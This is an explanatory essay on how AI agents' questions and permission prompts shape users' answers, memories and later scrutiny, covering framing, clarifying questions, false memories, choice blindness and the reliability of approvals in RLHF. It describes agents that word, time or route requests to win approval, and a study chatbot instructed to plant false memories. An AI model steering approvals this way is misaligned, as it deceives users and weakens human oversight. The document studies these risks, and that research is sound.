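1. **Displaying a quantity.** The screen showed each path's points so far or its regret, without telling people to use the figure.
2. **Training.** People learned to calculate one of the quantities and practised choosing by it, with feedback.
3. **Rewording the question.** Instead of "Which path do you prefer?", people saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

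The table shows how often people chose the path each model favoured, first in a comparison group and then in the group the researchers tried to steer towards that model.

| Method | People per group | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying a quantity | 39 to 43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, then a different game | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
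| Rewording the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Displaying the quantities worked for both models, but a developer could rarely do this, because calculating the quantities requires already knowing the person's goals. Training also worked for both models within the same game, but only the training in partial return still had an effect when people moved to a different game. The researchers suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a new game was too tiring.

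Rewording had a smaller effect, and only the question about immediate outcomes clearly changed people's choices. In another version of the game, where tunnels sent the van to random places, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to encourage a third way of choosing, based on expected results. The only significant shift was towards regret. Even researchers who study preference models couldn't reliably predict the effect of a new wording.

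Each group in the rewording experiment had only nine people, who made more than 430 choices between them. The statistical tests treated these choices as separate observations. One or two unusual people could therefore have had a large influence on the result.

The changed answers usually helped the algorithm learn goals that led to better play. Training people in partial return was an exception. Their answers matched the model more closely than the comparison group's did, but the algorithm did worse with them.

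Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they changed how people expressed their goals without changing the goals themselves. Everyone learned the game's scoring before making any choices, and the researchers excluded people who didn't understand it. One objection is that the methods may just have taught people the scoring better. The researchers reply that the better-informed group's choices should then have fitted both models best. Instead, each group's choices generally fitted best with the model the researchers had chosen for it. They accept that people may still have learned somewhat more about the scoring.

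A survey after the training supports their claim but also shows a drawback. On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), people trained to choose by regret rated their agreement with that rule 6.3 on average, while those trained to choose by partial return rated their agreement with theirs 4.2. The partial return group had learned to follow a rule without being convinced by it, so although their goals may have stayed the same, their answers had become a poorer guide to which path they thought was better.

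The claim is also harder to defend outside a game. The experimenters supplied the goals as a list of points, so the answers had fixed goals to express. A user who is asked about old photos may form a preference while answering, in which case the wording may help create the goal as well as the answer. For instance, a coding agent could show a user two half-finished repairs, a quick patch and a slower rebuild. Asking "Which has better results so far?" favours the patch, while asking "Which reflects better judgement?" favours the rebuild. The user may not have had a view until the agent asked.

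### Whether responding to a frame is a mistake

Tversky and Kahneman treat these reversals as failures of consistency. They compare a change in wording to a change in where a person stands when looking at two mountains, which shouldn't alter their judgement of which is taller. On this view, someone who accepts a treatment with an 80% survival rate but refuses it when told of a 20% mortality rate must be making a mistake, because the two rates are equivalent.

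Sher and McKenzie argue in *Framing Effects and Rationality* that logically equivalent statements can give a listener different information. Two statements are logically equivalent if each must be true whenever the other is, but speakers don't choose between them at random. People are more likely to call a glass half empty if it used to be full, so a listener who hears "half empty" has some reason to think it was full before. Sher and McKenzie call two frames information equivalent only if the choice between them reveals nothing relevant to the decision.

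Their argument follows from basic probability. Suppose a speaker is more likely to use frame A when some condition C is true than when it is false:

P("A" | C) > P("A" | not C)

If A and B are the only two frames available, it follows that

P(C | "A") > P(C | "B")

so hearing A should make the listener more confident that C is true. If doctors tend to mention survival when a treatment is better than usual, a patient who responds to the word "survival" is using real evidence.

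The same reasoning could explain some of the other effects. A witness may assume that a questioner who says "smashed" knows the collision was violent, and someone filling in a survey may assume that its options cover the normal range.

Sher and McKenzie acknowledge that it is less clear whether this explains the disease problem. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, describes a different explanation suggested by the psychologist David Mandel. People may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". In that case, the certain option as they read it would be better in the first version, and it would be sensible for them to change their answer. The replication by Klein and colleagues can't settle this, because it kept the ambiguous wording.

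### When the speaker has a stake in the answer

A speaker's wording is useful evidence only if it depends on the facts. Suppose an agent has a plan that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and says it "keeps 95% of your files" instead of "deletes 5%". The user's conclusion should depend on when the agent uses the favourable wording. The figures are invented.

| The agent's habit | Uses "keeps 95%" when the plan is safe | Uses it when the plan is unsafe | Chance that the plan is safe, given this wording |
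|---|---|---|---|
| Wording reflects what it found | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Always uses the favourable wording | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Uses it most when it expects a refusal | 60% | 90% | 40% |

In the first case, a user who feels reassured is right to be. In the second, the wording is worthless as evidence. The same is true of the wording in a fixed template that a developer wrote before the agent had a plan. In the third, favourable wording is a reason for suspicion. Training that rewards an agent for getting approvals might lead to the second or third case. A user who assumes the first case but is in the second will think the plan is 80% likely to be safe when the true figure is 50%.

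By Sher and McKenzie's argument, the listener is therefore reasoning sensibly, but a speaker can still exploit that reasoning. People who are good at inferring a speaker's views from wording may even be easier to influence. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, had 597 people read a report that girls and boys do equally well at maths. Some versions said that girls do as well as boys, which makes boys sound like the standard, and others said that boys do as well as girls. People then had to choose which group was naturally more skilled. Those who were better at this kind of inference were more likely to choose the group that the wording treated as the standard.

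Some participants were less swayed by the wording. The researchers asked them all afterwards which part of the report had influenced them most. Among those who didn't mention the comparisons, 77% chose boys after reading that girls do as well as boys, compared with 35% after reading the reverse. Among those who did mention them, the figures were 51% and 29%. But in a further experiment about groups with no such stereotype, people who mentioned the comparisons were no better at resisting them. Noticing the wording seems to help only when people also have a reason to distrust what it implies. A user who doesn't know that an agent benefits from a "yes" may not have that reason.

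### Two prompts for the same action

The following example is an illustration, not a measured result. An agent wants to clean up a list of 1,000 customer records by permanently deleting 50 and keeping the rest. It could use either of these prompts, both of which list "Yes" first and preselect it:

- **Prompt 1:** "The clean-up will keep 950 of the 1,000 records. Should I go ahead?"
- **Prompt 2:** "The clean-up will permanently delete 50 of the 1,000 records. Should I cancel it?"

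The two prompts describe the same action and offer the same two outcomes, so a user with a settled view should say yes to one and no to the other. Several effects could lead the user to answer inconsistently.

| Effect | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain or loss frame | Draws attention to the records that remain | Draws attention to the records that disappear |
| Agreement bias | Favours going ahead | Favours cancelling |
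| Order and default | Favour going ahead | Favour cancelling |
| Inference about the agent | Suggests that the agent sees no problem | Suggests that the agent has found a problem |

All of these would lead to more approvals with Prompt 1. A reluctance to forbid things might have the opposite effect, if it extends to cancelling. Some users might also expect an ordinary request for approval and click "Yes" to Prompt 2 without noticing the word "cancel", so the agent would record a refusal from someone who meant to approve.

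Other effects would not make answers to the two prompts differ. Both prompts are worded as if the list needs cleaning up, and neither includes an option to archive the 50 records. A user who wanted to archive the records or leave the list alone might answer both prompts consistently and never get the chance to say so.

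## What being asked does to later judgement

After answering an agent's question, a person may check its work less carefully, remember an event differently, or come to prefer an option because they believe they chose it. So even a question that improves the agent's work can make the user less likely to catch the remaining mistakes.

### Checking less after clarifying questions

*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 180 people recruited online. Each person used an AI assistant for three of six everyday decisions: buying earbuds, installing a smart lock, planning a night in New York, renting an apartment, buying a car and arranging a group dinner. Half the people received a recommendation straight away, and the other half first answered two clarifying questions.

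Each decision had three parts, and each part combined a firm requirement with a preference. In the smart lock task, for example, installation had to happen within a week, but users could fit the lock themselves or pay someone to do it. The clarifying questions covered the preferences in two of the three parts, and the recommendation followed the user's answers. The software picked an option at random wherever the assistant hadn't asked.

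The researchers prepared the recommendations in advance so that they could plant faults. Each person saw one recommendation that met every requirement and two that each broke one requirement. A faulty recommendation might let the user fit the lock themselves, as they wanted, but include a bracket that takes two weeks to arrive. The requirements appeared beside the recommendation, so people could find the fault by comparing the two. They could accept the recommendation unchanged, or mark the parts they wanted changed and write a request.

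| Measure | No questions | After two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reviewing a recommendation | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Sound recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Faults described in a written request | 38% | 30% |
| Faults people later said they had noticed | 50% | 40% |

The first three differences were statistically significant, but the last two were not. The study may have been too small to detect an effect on how often people found faults. The gap between the acceptance rates for sound and faulty recommendations was about the same in both groups (22 and 24 percentage points). The questions seem to have made people more willing to accept any recommendation, without making them clearly worse at telling sound ones from faulty ones.

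People who had answered questions accepted faulty recommendations more often when the fault was in a part the assistant had asked about (60%) than when it was in the part it hadn't asked about (43%). People who got no questions accepted 39%, so most of the extra acceptance involved faults in the parts the assistant had asked about. People also described the fault less often when it was in one of those parts (23% compared with 37%).

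The shorter review time is harder to interpret. It doesn't include the time people spent answering the questions, and someone who has already thought about two of the three parts may read faster. That familiarity is a less convincing explanation for accepting a plan that misses its deadline.

The decisions had no real consequences, and people might check more carefully before spending their own money. The faults were also hard to spot, and many people missed them even with the requirements on the same screen. In a pilot with 21 people, only six spotted a broken requirement. Only one spotted a factual error that contradicted the assistant's sources, so the researchers left factual errors out of the main experiment. Participants missed faults even though 143 of the 180 said they always or often compare options and check details themselves when they use AI.

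### When a matter feels settled

Zheng and colleagues suggest that grounding, a process the psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan described in 1991, may explain these results. In conversation, people ask questions, answer them and acknowledge the answers until they have enough evidence that they understand each other. Grounding gives two speakers a sense that a matter is settled, but it only shows that they understand each other well enough to continue, and what one of them says next can still be wrong.

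A user who says "I'll fit the lock myself" and then reads a plan that has them fitting it can see that the assistant understood. Installation then seems settled, so the user may not check when the bracket will arrive.

People's ratings fit this explanation. On a seven-point scale, those who had answered questions rated the assistant higher on understanding what mattered to them (5.4 compared with 4.9) and reported less need to double-check its plans (5.1 compared with 5.7). They also felt they had fewer requirements to keep track of. Their general trust in the assistant was not significantly higher, which suggests they thought this particular task was under control rather than that the assistant was more reliable. However, 81% agreed to some extent that the questions had made them trust the final response more.

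The experiment can't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of receiving a personalised answer. The parts the assistant asked about also matched the user's tastes, while the remaining part matched them only by chance. People may skim a paragraph that suits them and look harder at one that doesn't, whether or not anyone asked them a question. To separate the two effects, researchers could ask people questions and ignore the answers, or personalise a recommendation using preferences collected much earlier. Zheng and colleagues think both effects probably contribute.

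This matters for agents that learn users' preferences by watching what they do. If personalisation is the main cause, these agents could make users less careful without asking them anything. If grounding is, the risk comes from the conversation, and an agent that asks many questions may increase it.

The experiment tested recommendations, but the same thing could happen with permission prompts. Suppose an agent asks whether to keep the older or newer copy of each duplicate file, and then asks permission to delete the rest. A user who chose the newer copies may check that the agent is keeping them without checking that the files are duplicates.

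### Questions that change what people remember

People often judge an agent's work from memory, and questions can also change what they remember, as the experiment with films of car accidents suggested. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a chatbot could distort memory more than a written list of questions.

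In one study, 200 people watched a two-and-a-half-minute silent film of a real shop robbery and were split into four groups of 50. One group took a memory test without being questioned first. The other three answered the same 25 yes-or-no questions before the test, five of which contained false details. One of these five questions asked about a security camera where the robbers "dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot. The second group answered in a written survey, the third answered a chatbot that followed a fixed script, and the fourth answered a chatbot that used a language model to comment on each reply.

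The table shows the average share of the five false details that people accepted in the memory test, first on the same day and then a week later.

| Group | Same day | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| No questioning | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Chatbot with a fixed script | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that commented on replies | 36.4% | 36.8% |

A week later, the fourth group still held its false memories and was still more confident in them than the group that had not been questioned. However, the gap between the two groups shrank from 25.6 to 16.4 percentage points, because the unquestioned group accepted more false details the second time. They may have confused what they had seen with what they had imagined or read since. The memory test could also have contributed, because it asked everyone about details that didn't exist, such as a robber's tattoo.

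The researchers instructed this chatbot to mislead people by confirming false answers and casting doubt on correct ones. When one person doubted that any of the robbers had a tattoo, the chatbot replied that this didn't match the records, and the person later reported having seen one. The 36.4% figure therefore doesn't show what happens when an ordinary assistant asks an honest question.

The other groups are more relevant to ordinary agents. The written survey included false details in its questions, and that alone produced twice as many false memories as no questioning. An agent that has misread a file could do the same by accident, for example by asking, "Should I use the deadline your manager gave you on Tuesday?" when the manager gave no deadline. The scripted chatbot was not significantly worse than the survey, so the conversational format may add little by itself, and the comments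 on people's replies seem to have had more effect.

MIT Media Lab describes an experiment in which 180 people read an article, then either read a summary of it or discussed it with a chatbot. A misleading chatbot caused significantly more false memories than a misleading summary. *Investigative interviews are key to solving crimes* reports ongoing research in which AI systems that validated and elaborated on people's accounts reduced the accuracy of their recall. An agent can therefore make someone's recall less accurate by praising their answer and adding plausible detail, even if it wasn't instructed to mislead.

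But questioning can also protect memory. In *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory* (Dando and Adam, 2025), a chatbot asked people straightforward questions ten minutes after they witnessed a mock event. In a full interview a week later, they recalled an average of 56.7 correct details out of 111, compared with 38.2 for people who had no early interview. They did not make significantly more errors. An early interview with a person worked about as well as the chatbot. The benefit was large, though each of the three groups had only 30 people.

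The choice of questions also seems to matter. *Tell Me What I Missed* (Zhou, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 28 people wrote witness statements with help from a GPT assistant. When the assistant followed a standard protocol for interviewing eyewitnesses, people's sense of how clearly they remembered the event was a better guide to their actual recall. With the ordinary assistant, people who felt they remembered clearly tended to trust its output more. The study is too small to settle much. Research on child witnesses is mixed. HEUNI's *Academic article on AI and child witness interviewing* describes experiments in which a language model's attempts to put children at ease seemed to improve their later recall, but the questions it wrote led to more errors about central parts of the event.

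### Choices that people never made

An agent may also misreport a user's earlier choice, swapping in a different one. People in Wu's experiment missed 91% of such swaps, and other research suggests that accepting a swap can change what a person chooses next.

*Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in which 40 people, mostly students, chose the more attractive of two faces in each of 15 pairs. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected face, then asked the person to explain why they had chosen it. People failed to detect about two-thirds of the swaps. When they later saw the same pairs, they repeated their original choice 93.3% of the time if there had been no swap, but only 56.6% of the time after a swap. After an undetected swap, they repeated it 43.8% of the time, so they picked the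 face they had first rejected more often than the one they had first chosen.

People may have repeated their original choice less often after a swap because they had spent longer looking at the rejected face. To test this, the researchers openly handed the rejected face to another group for ten seconds. This group repeated their original choice 78.3% of the time, compared with about 61% after a swap in the same experiment. Looking longer may have had some effect, but the false belief about which face they had chosen seems to have had more.

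Judgements about faces in a laboratory are trivial, and the effect on them may not last. Taya and colleagues (2014) found that a similar effect with faces had disappeared after a week. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) reports longer-lasting changes in political opinions. In two experiments, a total of 372 people marked on a scale how far they agreed with 12 proposals, such as moving control of Swedish schools from local to national government. They then went over four of their answers with an experimenter, but the software had moved two of these to the opposite side of the scale. Participants could correct any answer they thought was wrong, and they corrected about half of the altered ones.

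A week later, 41% of the altered answers that people had accepted in the first experiment were on the opposite side from the original, compared with 12% of unaltered answers. In the second experiment, the figures were 47% and 17%. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because people were more likely to accept a change to an opinion they weren't confident about, and those opinions may change anyway. A fairer comparison also includes the alterations that people corrected. In that comparison, altered answers had moved about 5 points further towards the false position on a 100-point scale than unaltered ones in the first experiment, and about 7 points further in the second.

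Half of the participants also had to explain each answer. Explaining an altered answer they had accepted moved their opinion roughly 10 points further than only confirming it. An agent that misremembers a preference and then asks "Why do you prefer that?" could therefore strengthen the mistake.

Correcting the record afterwards may not fully reverse the effect. In *I Choose, Therefore I Like*, even after people learned that their supposed choices of faces had been random, they still liked those faces more than they had before. An agent that wrongly says "You prefer short replies" may therefore help make this true. If it asks a month later and the user agrees, that would be poor evidence that the original record was correct.

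### Weighing the costs against the benefits

Clarifying questions also had benefits. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, people who had answered questions were more satisfied with the assistant (5.3 out of 7, compared with 4.9 for the other group). They asked for a change to suit their tastes in 11% of cases, compared with 19% for the other group. On average, they rated the questions' usefulness between 7 and 8 out of 10, and few found them a burden. However, these questions had passed a quality check, and earlier research on search tools found that poor clarifying questions made searches harder.

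Whether asking does more good than harm depends on how often the assistant is wrong and how much its mistakes matter. Suppose one recommendation in ten is faulty and people accept recommendations at the rates in the experiment. Over 1,000 recommendations, asking questions would lead people to accept 135 more sound ones without changes (900 × 0.15) and 13 more faulty ones (100 × 0.13). Asking would be worthwhile if the harm from accepting a faulty recommendation is less than about ten times the benefit of accepting a sound one unchanged. If half of the recommendations were faulty, the figures would be 75 and 65, and there would be little reason to ask unless the faults were trivial.

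The experiment is only a rough guide, because two-thirds of its recommendations were faulty and people may be less alert when faults are rare. The researchers also fixed the number of faults in advance, so their results can't show how many mistakes a question might prevent. An agent that doesn't ask which of two folders to delete may delete the wrong one, which could be far worse than a user checking its plan too quickly.

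When the choice is a restaurant, asking probably does more good than harm. The agent may still need to ask before a large payment or a permanent deletion, but the user's later approval of the plan is then weaker evidence that the plan is sound. Zheng and colleagues suggest that software should check its own work more thoroughly on the matters it has asked about, since it can identify them. They also suggest showing users which requirements it has checked, but warn that marking a whole topic as "covered" could make people even less likely to check it themselves.

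## What an agent can infer from an unreliable answer

When a user approves an action, the agent has to decide how much the approval changes the chance that the action is harmful. If people approve almost everything, their approval changes that chance very little. Bayes' rule, the standard way of updating a probability on new evidence, gives the size of the change if someone has measured how often people approve harmful and harmless requests.

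### How much an approval lowers the risk

Let h be the probability, before anyone answers, that an action is harmful. Let m be the unsafe approval rate and f the false refusal rate. A person approves a harmful action with probability m and a harmless one with probability 1 − f, so

P(harmful | approved) = h·m / (h·m + (1 − h)(1 − f))

The numerator is the share of all requests that are harmful and that people approve, and the denominator is the share that people approve, harmful or not.

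The table applies this to 10,000 requests, of which 200 (2%) are harmful. One column uses the rate at which Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command, and the other the results for Hossain and colleagues' ledger.

| | Testers | Ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe approval rate (m) | 86.4% | 24.2% |
| False refusal rate (f) | 3% | 14.2% |
| Harmful requests approved | 173 | 48 |
| Harmless requests approved | 9,506 | 8,408 |
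| Risk after an approval | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Risk after a refusal | 8.5% | 9.8% |

With the testers' rate, an approval lowers the risk from 2% only to about 1.8%. With the ledger it falls to about 0.6%.

These figures are illustrative, because the inputs come from different studies and the 2% is invented. The 3% is the share of permission prompts that Claude Code users reject in ordinary work, and some of those rejections must be correct. This hardly affects the result, because the risk would be 1.7% even with no false refusals. A bigger problem is that half of the requests in the ledger study were unsafe, which may have made people more suspicious than they would be at work.

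A shorter version of the rule uses odds, the chance of harm divided by the chance of no harm. An approval multiplies the odds by m / (1 − f), which is 0.89 for the testers and 0.28 for the ledger. If this ratio is 1, the approval carries no information. That happens whenever a harmful request looks exactly like a harmless one, as with the two versions of `make clean`, because people then approve both equally often. The average for a group of reviewers can therefore make approval of a hidden danger look more informative than it is.

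The starting risk also matters. Suppose an agent has just read a file containing suspicious instructions, and the chance that its next action is harmful has risen to 20%. An approval would lower that to about 18% at the testers' rates and 7% with the ledger, so the agent would be wrong to disregard the file because the user clicked "Yes".

### Learning from comparisons

Developers face the same problem when they learn from thousands of comparisons. The formula that RLHF commonly uses to predict choices from scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Turned around, it gives the gap between two scores from P, the share of people who prefer A:

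r(A) − r(B) = ln(P / (1 − P))

If 75 out of 100 annotators prefer response A to response B, the gap between A and B is ln 3, or about 1.1. If 75 out of 100 also prefer B to a third response, C, the gap between A and C is about 2.2, and the model predicts that 90% of people would prefer A to C, even if nobody has compared the two.

During training, the reward model's penalty for each recorded choice is −ln of the probability it assigned to that choice. With a 75–25 split, a gap of 1.1 between the two scores gives an average penalty of 0.56. A gap of 3 would give 0.80, because the model would have assigned too low a probability to the choices of the 25 people who disagreed. Disagreement therefore keeps the scores close together.

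A 50–50 split could mean that two responses are equally good, that annotators have no opinion, or that annotators chose whichever response came first and half of them saw A first. The model gives both responses the same score in every case. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that such models can't distinguish a weak preference from a non-attitude, or from answers that vary with the wording or order. Wu adds that developers usually collect only one annotation for each pair, and so assume that another annotator or another wording would have led to the same scores.

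### Why more answers don't always help

Repetition reduces random error. Suppose each annotator independently picks the better of two responses 70% of the time. A developer who asks several people and takes the majority answer is more likely to get the right one than a developer who asks a single person. But if the question's wording leads 60% of people to pick the worse response, asking more people makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

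| Number of annotators | Majority is right when each is right 70% of the time | Majority is right when each is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 5 | 84% | 32% |
| 25 | 98% | 15% |

Ratings work in a similar way. If each rating is the true value plus a shared bias b plus a random error with standard deviation σ, the average of n independent ratings has an expected squared error of

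b² + σ² / n

If each annotator's answer has a random error of 20 points, averaging 100 answers reduces that error to about 2 points, but a 10-point bias that all the annotators share stays at 10 however many people answer.

Different kinds of reviewers can also make the same errors. If the mistakes of Anthropic's testers had been unrelated to those of the automatic reviewer, the testers would have refused about 16 of the commands that the reviewer missed, but they refused six. Some commands were probably hard for both to recognise, so an agent shouldn't treat approvals from a person and a model as two independent pieces of evidence. The same applies to approvals from two colleagues who read the same misleading prompt.

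### Training on reversed labels

Wu tested how much labeling error a reward model can tolerate. The training data were 160,800 pairs of chatbot responses from a public dataset, each labeled with the response an annotator preferred. Wu reversed 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels at random, trained reward models on each version, and tested them on 8,552 pairs with the original labels. One type of model had 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and the other had 2 billion.

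Wu measured the reward signal, which is the average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses. According to a fitted curve, the signal halved when 16.3% of labels were reversed for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger one. Accuracy, the share of pairs in which the preferred response scored higher, fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed, and by 4.5 points with 30%.

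Under the Bradley-Terry formula, if 90% of people prefer A to B, A scores 2.2 higher than B. If someone reverses one label in five at random, the recorded share preferring A falls to 74% (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2), and the gap in scores falls by more than half, to about 1.05. A still scores higher, so an accuracy test that checks only which option scores higher would not reveal the errors.

Randomly reversing labels mostly made the models less confident. When half of the labels were reversed, the share of confident, correct predictions fell from 39% to almost nothing, but confident mistakes did not become more common. The models trained on those labels had nothing to learn from and tended to rank responses by length.

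Wu also checked whether a weaker signal led to worse choices. A language model wrote 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. For each prompt, the reward models picked the response they scored highest, and a reward model trained on the original labels judged the picks. When half of a model's training labels were reversed, its picks were no better than random ones. Its own scores still rose as it had more responses to choose from, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have seen steady improvement.

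Which labels were wrong also mattered. Wu again reversed 30% of the labels, choosing either close pairs, which had the smallest gaps, or clear pairs, which had the largest. Errors on close pairs removed nearly all of the signal, and the smaller model disagreed with a model trained on the original labels about 40% of test pairs. When the errors were on clear pairs, most of the signal remained and the models disagreed about 23% of test pairs. This is worrying because people answer least consistently when options are close. It is also a little surprising, since a reversed label on a clear pair should pull the scores strongly in the wrong direction. Wu suggests that the model learns more from close pairs, but the experiment doesn't establish why.

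These percentages are not a safe limit for real annotation. Wu estimates that 10% to 15% of the labels were already wrong before any were reversed. Commercial reward models are also much larger and may tolerate more errors. Most of the reversals were random, whereas a badly worded question would skew many labels in the same direction.

### Telling goals from mistakes

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that behaviour alone isn't enough for an agent to correct for people's mistakes and work out what they really want.

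They describe a person as a pair. The reward function R represents the person's goals, and the planner p represents how the person turns goals into behaviour, including every bias and mistake. An observer sees only the behaviour, π, where

p(R) = π

Many pairs of preferences and ways of choosing produce the same behavior, π. A user who approves the deletion of old photos may want the space and know what they are doing, or they may want to keep the photos and have clicked "Yes" out of habit.

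Observing more of a person's behaviour isn't enough to reveal their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation. Even then, the behaviour is compatible with any goals, because some planner would turn those goals into exactly those actions. If the observer has no other information, then for anything it does, the person might have goals that make its choice at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

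A natural response is to choose the simplest explanation, as scientists often do. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can produce a pair. They then reverse both parts. Let −R be the opposite of the person's goals, and let −p be a planner that treats any goals it receives as their opposite. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

Someone who loves their photos and usually protects them behaves exactly like someone who hates their photos and usually fails to get rid of them. The second description adds only two minus signs, so it is almost as simple as the first.

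They also argue that the realistic explanation is more complicated than some absurd ones, such as that the person has no goals and carries out a fixed list of actions. A realistic explanation has to include how strong each bias is and when it applies. This argument is weaker, and they present it as a conjecture. One objection is that a realistic explanation could be complicated and still be the simplest way to produce such complicated behaviour. By reasoning similar to theirs, simplicity also couldn't help physicists separate the laws of nature from the universe's starting conditions, which many people would reject. But even if the objection succeeds, the reversed pair remains a problem. A strict search for the shortest program might reject it for its extra minus signs, but the difference in length would be tiny and could depend on the programming language.

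Armstrong and Mindermann say that learning about people's goals requires normative assumptions, but they don't conclude that it is hopeless. These are assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. People rely on them whenever they judge that a friend has made a bad decision. The Bradley-Terry model also relies on a normative assumption, which is that people choose the better option more often than the worse one. With the opposite assumption, every score would change sign and the model would fit the data equally well.

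*Human irrationality* (2021) argues that an agent that treats people as rational can reach worse conclusions than one that ignores their behaviour and keeps its original guess. But it also argues that an agent with a correct model of people's mistakes can learn more from their behaviour than it would if they behaved perfectly. For example, someone who always picks the better of two options reveals only which one they prefer. If they make more mistakes when the options are closer in value, how often they pick the worse one also reveals how strong their preference is.

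Another reply is to look at how a person reaches a decision. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a very strong hand in a poker game against Bob, who is betting confidently. If she wants his money, she stays in because she has calculated from the cards that she will probably win. If she wants to flatter him by losing, she stays in because she has concluded from his manner that he will probably win. Her action is the same in both cases, but the information she used would reveal her goal.

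This still takes some assumptions, because an observer looking inside Alice's brain would have to know which activity represents her chance of winning. In an online discussion with Armstrong, the researcher Steven Byrnes asked whether a perfect model of the brain would help. He guessed that it would not without a way to read beliefs, preferences and biases from the model.

An agent might be able to see whether a user opened a folder of photos before approving its deletion. A user who looked through the photos for two minutes probably wants them gone, while one who clicked "Yes" in half a second may not have read the question. Both conclusions rest on assumptions about how people behave, but most users would probably accept those assumptions.

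### Acting on a doubtful answer

An agent that is unsure what an answer means can still choose an action that would be acceptable under several explanations. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, takes this approach when a user's goals are unclear. It tells models to minimise the expected irreversible harm from a misunderstanding. In one example, a user asks for old promotional emails to be deleted, and the model offers to archive them instead.

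The approval calculation can help with this choice. Suppose that wrongly deleting a folder would lose 500 minutes of work, and archiving it first takes one minute. After an approval, the expected loss from deleting the folder is about 9 minutes at the testers' rates and about 3 minutes with the ledger, so archiving is worthwhile in both cases. If a wrong deletion would lose only 50 minutes of work, the expected losses fall to 0.9 and 0.3 minutes, and the agent might as well delete the folder without archiving it.

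Further evidence is most useful when it doesn't depend on the same person's judgement. An agent that doubts an approval could look for a backup, or do a trial run, which OpenAI recommends before irreversible steps. Suppose a check flags 95% of harmful actions and 5% of harmless ones, and its mistakes are unrelated to the user's. If the action passed the check, the risk would fall from 1.8% to about 0.1%, a much larger change than the approval made. Asking the user again would probably help less, because the user may still not know what the folder contains.

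Sometimes an agent can't take a reversible step or get more evidence, as when it is about to send a confidential file to a stranger. If the possible harm is serious enough, the agent should decline to proceed and explain why. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says Claude shouldn't take actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, even if someone asks it to. It also lists checking in more than necessary on simple tasks as a fault, so a small doubt isn't enough reason to stop.

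### Permission and evidence

An approval gives the agent permission to act and is also evidence about whether the action is safe. It can be valid permission but nearly worthless evidence. If a user knows that a folder of their own drafts has no backup and still wants to delete it, the agent may do so, even though the approval doesn't make the loss any smaller. But if the agent has found signs that the folder belongs to a colleague, the user's "yes" doesn't make those signs less worrying, and the user may have no right to give permission.

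In the earlier table, more than 90% of the refused requests were harmless, so a refusal is weak evidence of danger. The agent still has to stop, because the user has withheld permission and doesn't need a good reason to do so. Anthropic similarly asks Claude to be more cautious about instructions that unlock new behaviour than about instructions to be more careful.

Evidence that an action is safe can't replace permission to take it. OpenAI requires its models to stay within the scope a user has agreed to, even when exceeding that scope seems to be in the user's interest. A tested backup may show that deleting a folder is harmless, but the agent still needs someone to authorize the deletion.

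The UT Austin lecture slides *Authorization you build* teach that an approval covers one exact effect in one exact state, never a goal, and that software should check the conditions again just before acting. If a user approves deleting a folder and someone then saves new photos in it, the agent should ask again. Similarly, if a user told the agent to send only totals and later approved sending report.csv without knowing that it contained raw invoices, the instruction to send only totals still applies.

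Treating approvals as weak evidence could make agents paternalistic, with every "yes" leading to more questions. An agent can avoid much of this by checking the facts itself and not questioning what the user wants. For example, if a user approves deleting their own photos, the agent can check whether a backup exists. If there isn't one, it can tell the user, and if the user still wants to delete the photos, the agent no longer has much reason to doubt the answer.

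## How agents can come to steer the answers they receive

An agent learns from people's answers, but it also affects those answers by choosing whom, when and how to ask. If developers reward an agent for getting approval, training will favour whatever wording, timing or choice of respondent produces approval, even if the agent has no plan to deceive anyone. The developers may not notice the problem, because a rising approval rate looks like better work.

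### Steering without a plan

Suppose an agent can describe the same clean-up in two ways. People approve 90% of the requests that call it "tidying" and 60% of those that mention deleted files. The agent starts by using each description half the time, and each round of training makes a description more common in proportion to its approval rate. The odds in favour of "tidying" then grow by a factor of 1.5 per round, and after ten rounds the agent uses that word about 98% of the time. People might approve "tidying" more often because it is clearer or because it hides the deletion, and the approval rate can't distinguish between these reasons.

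These figures are invented. The timing of an agent's requests could drift in the same way. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session, so an agent that saved its risky requests until then would get more approvals. An agent would also get more approvals if it took its questions to a colleague who rarely refuses.

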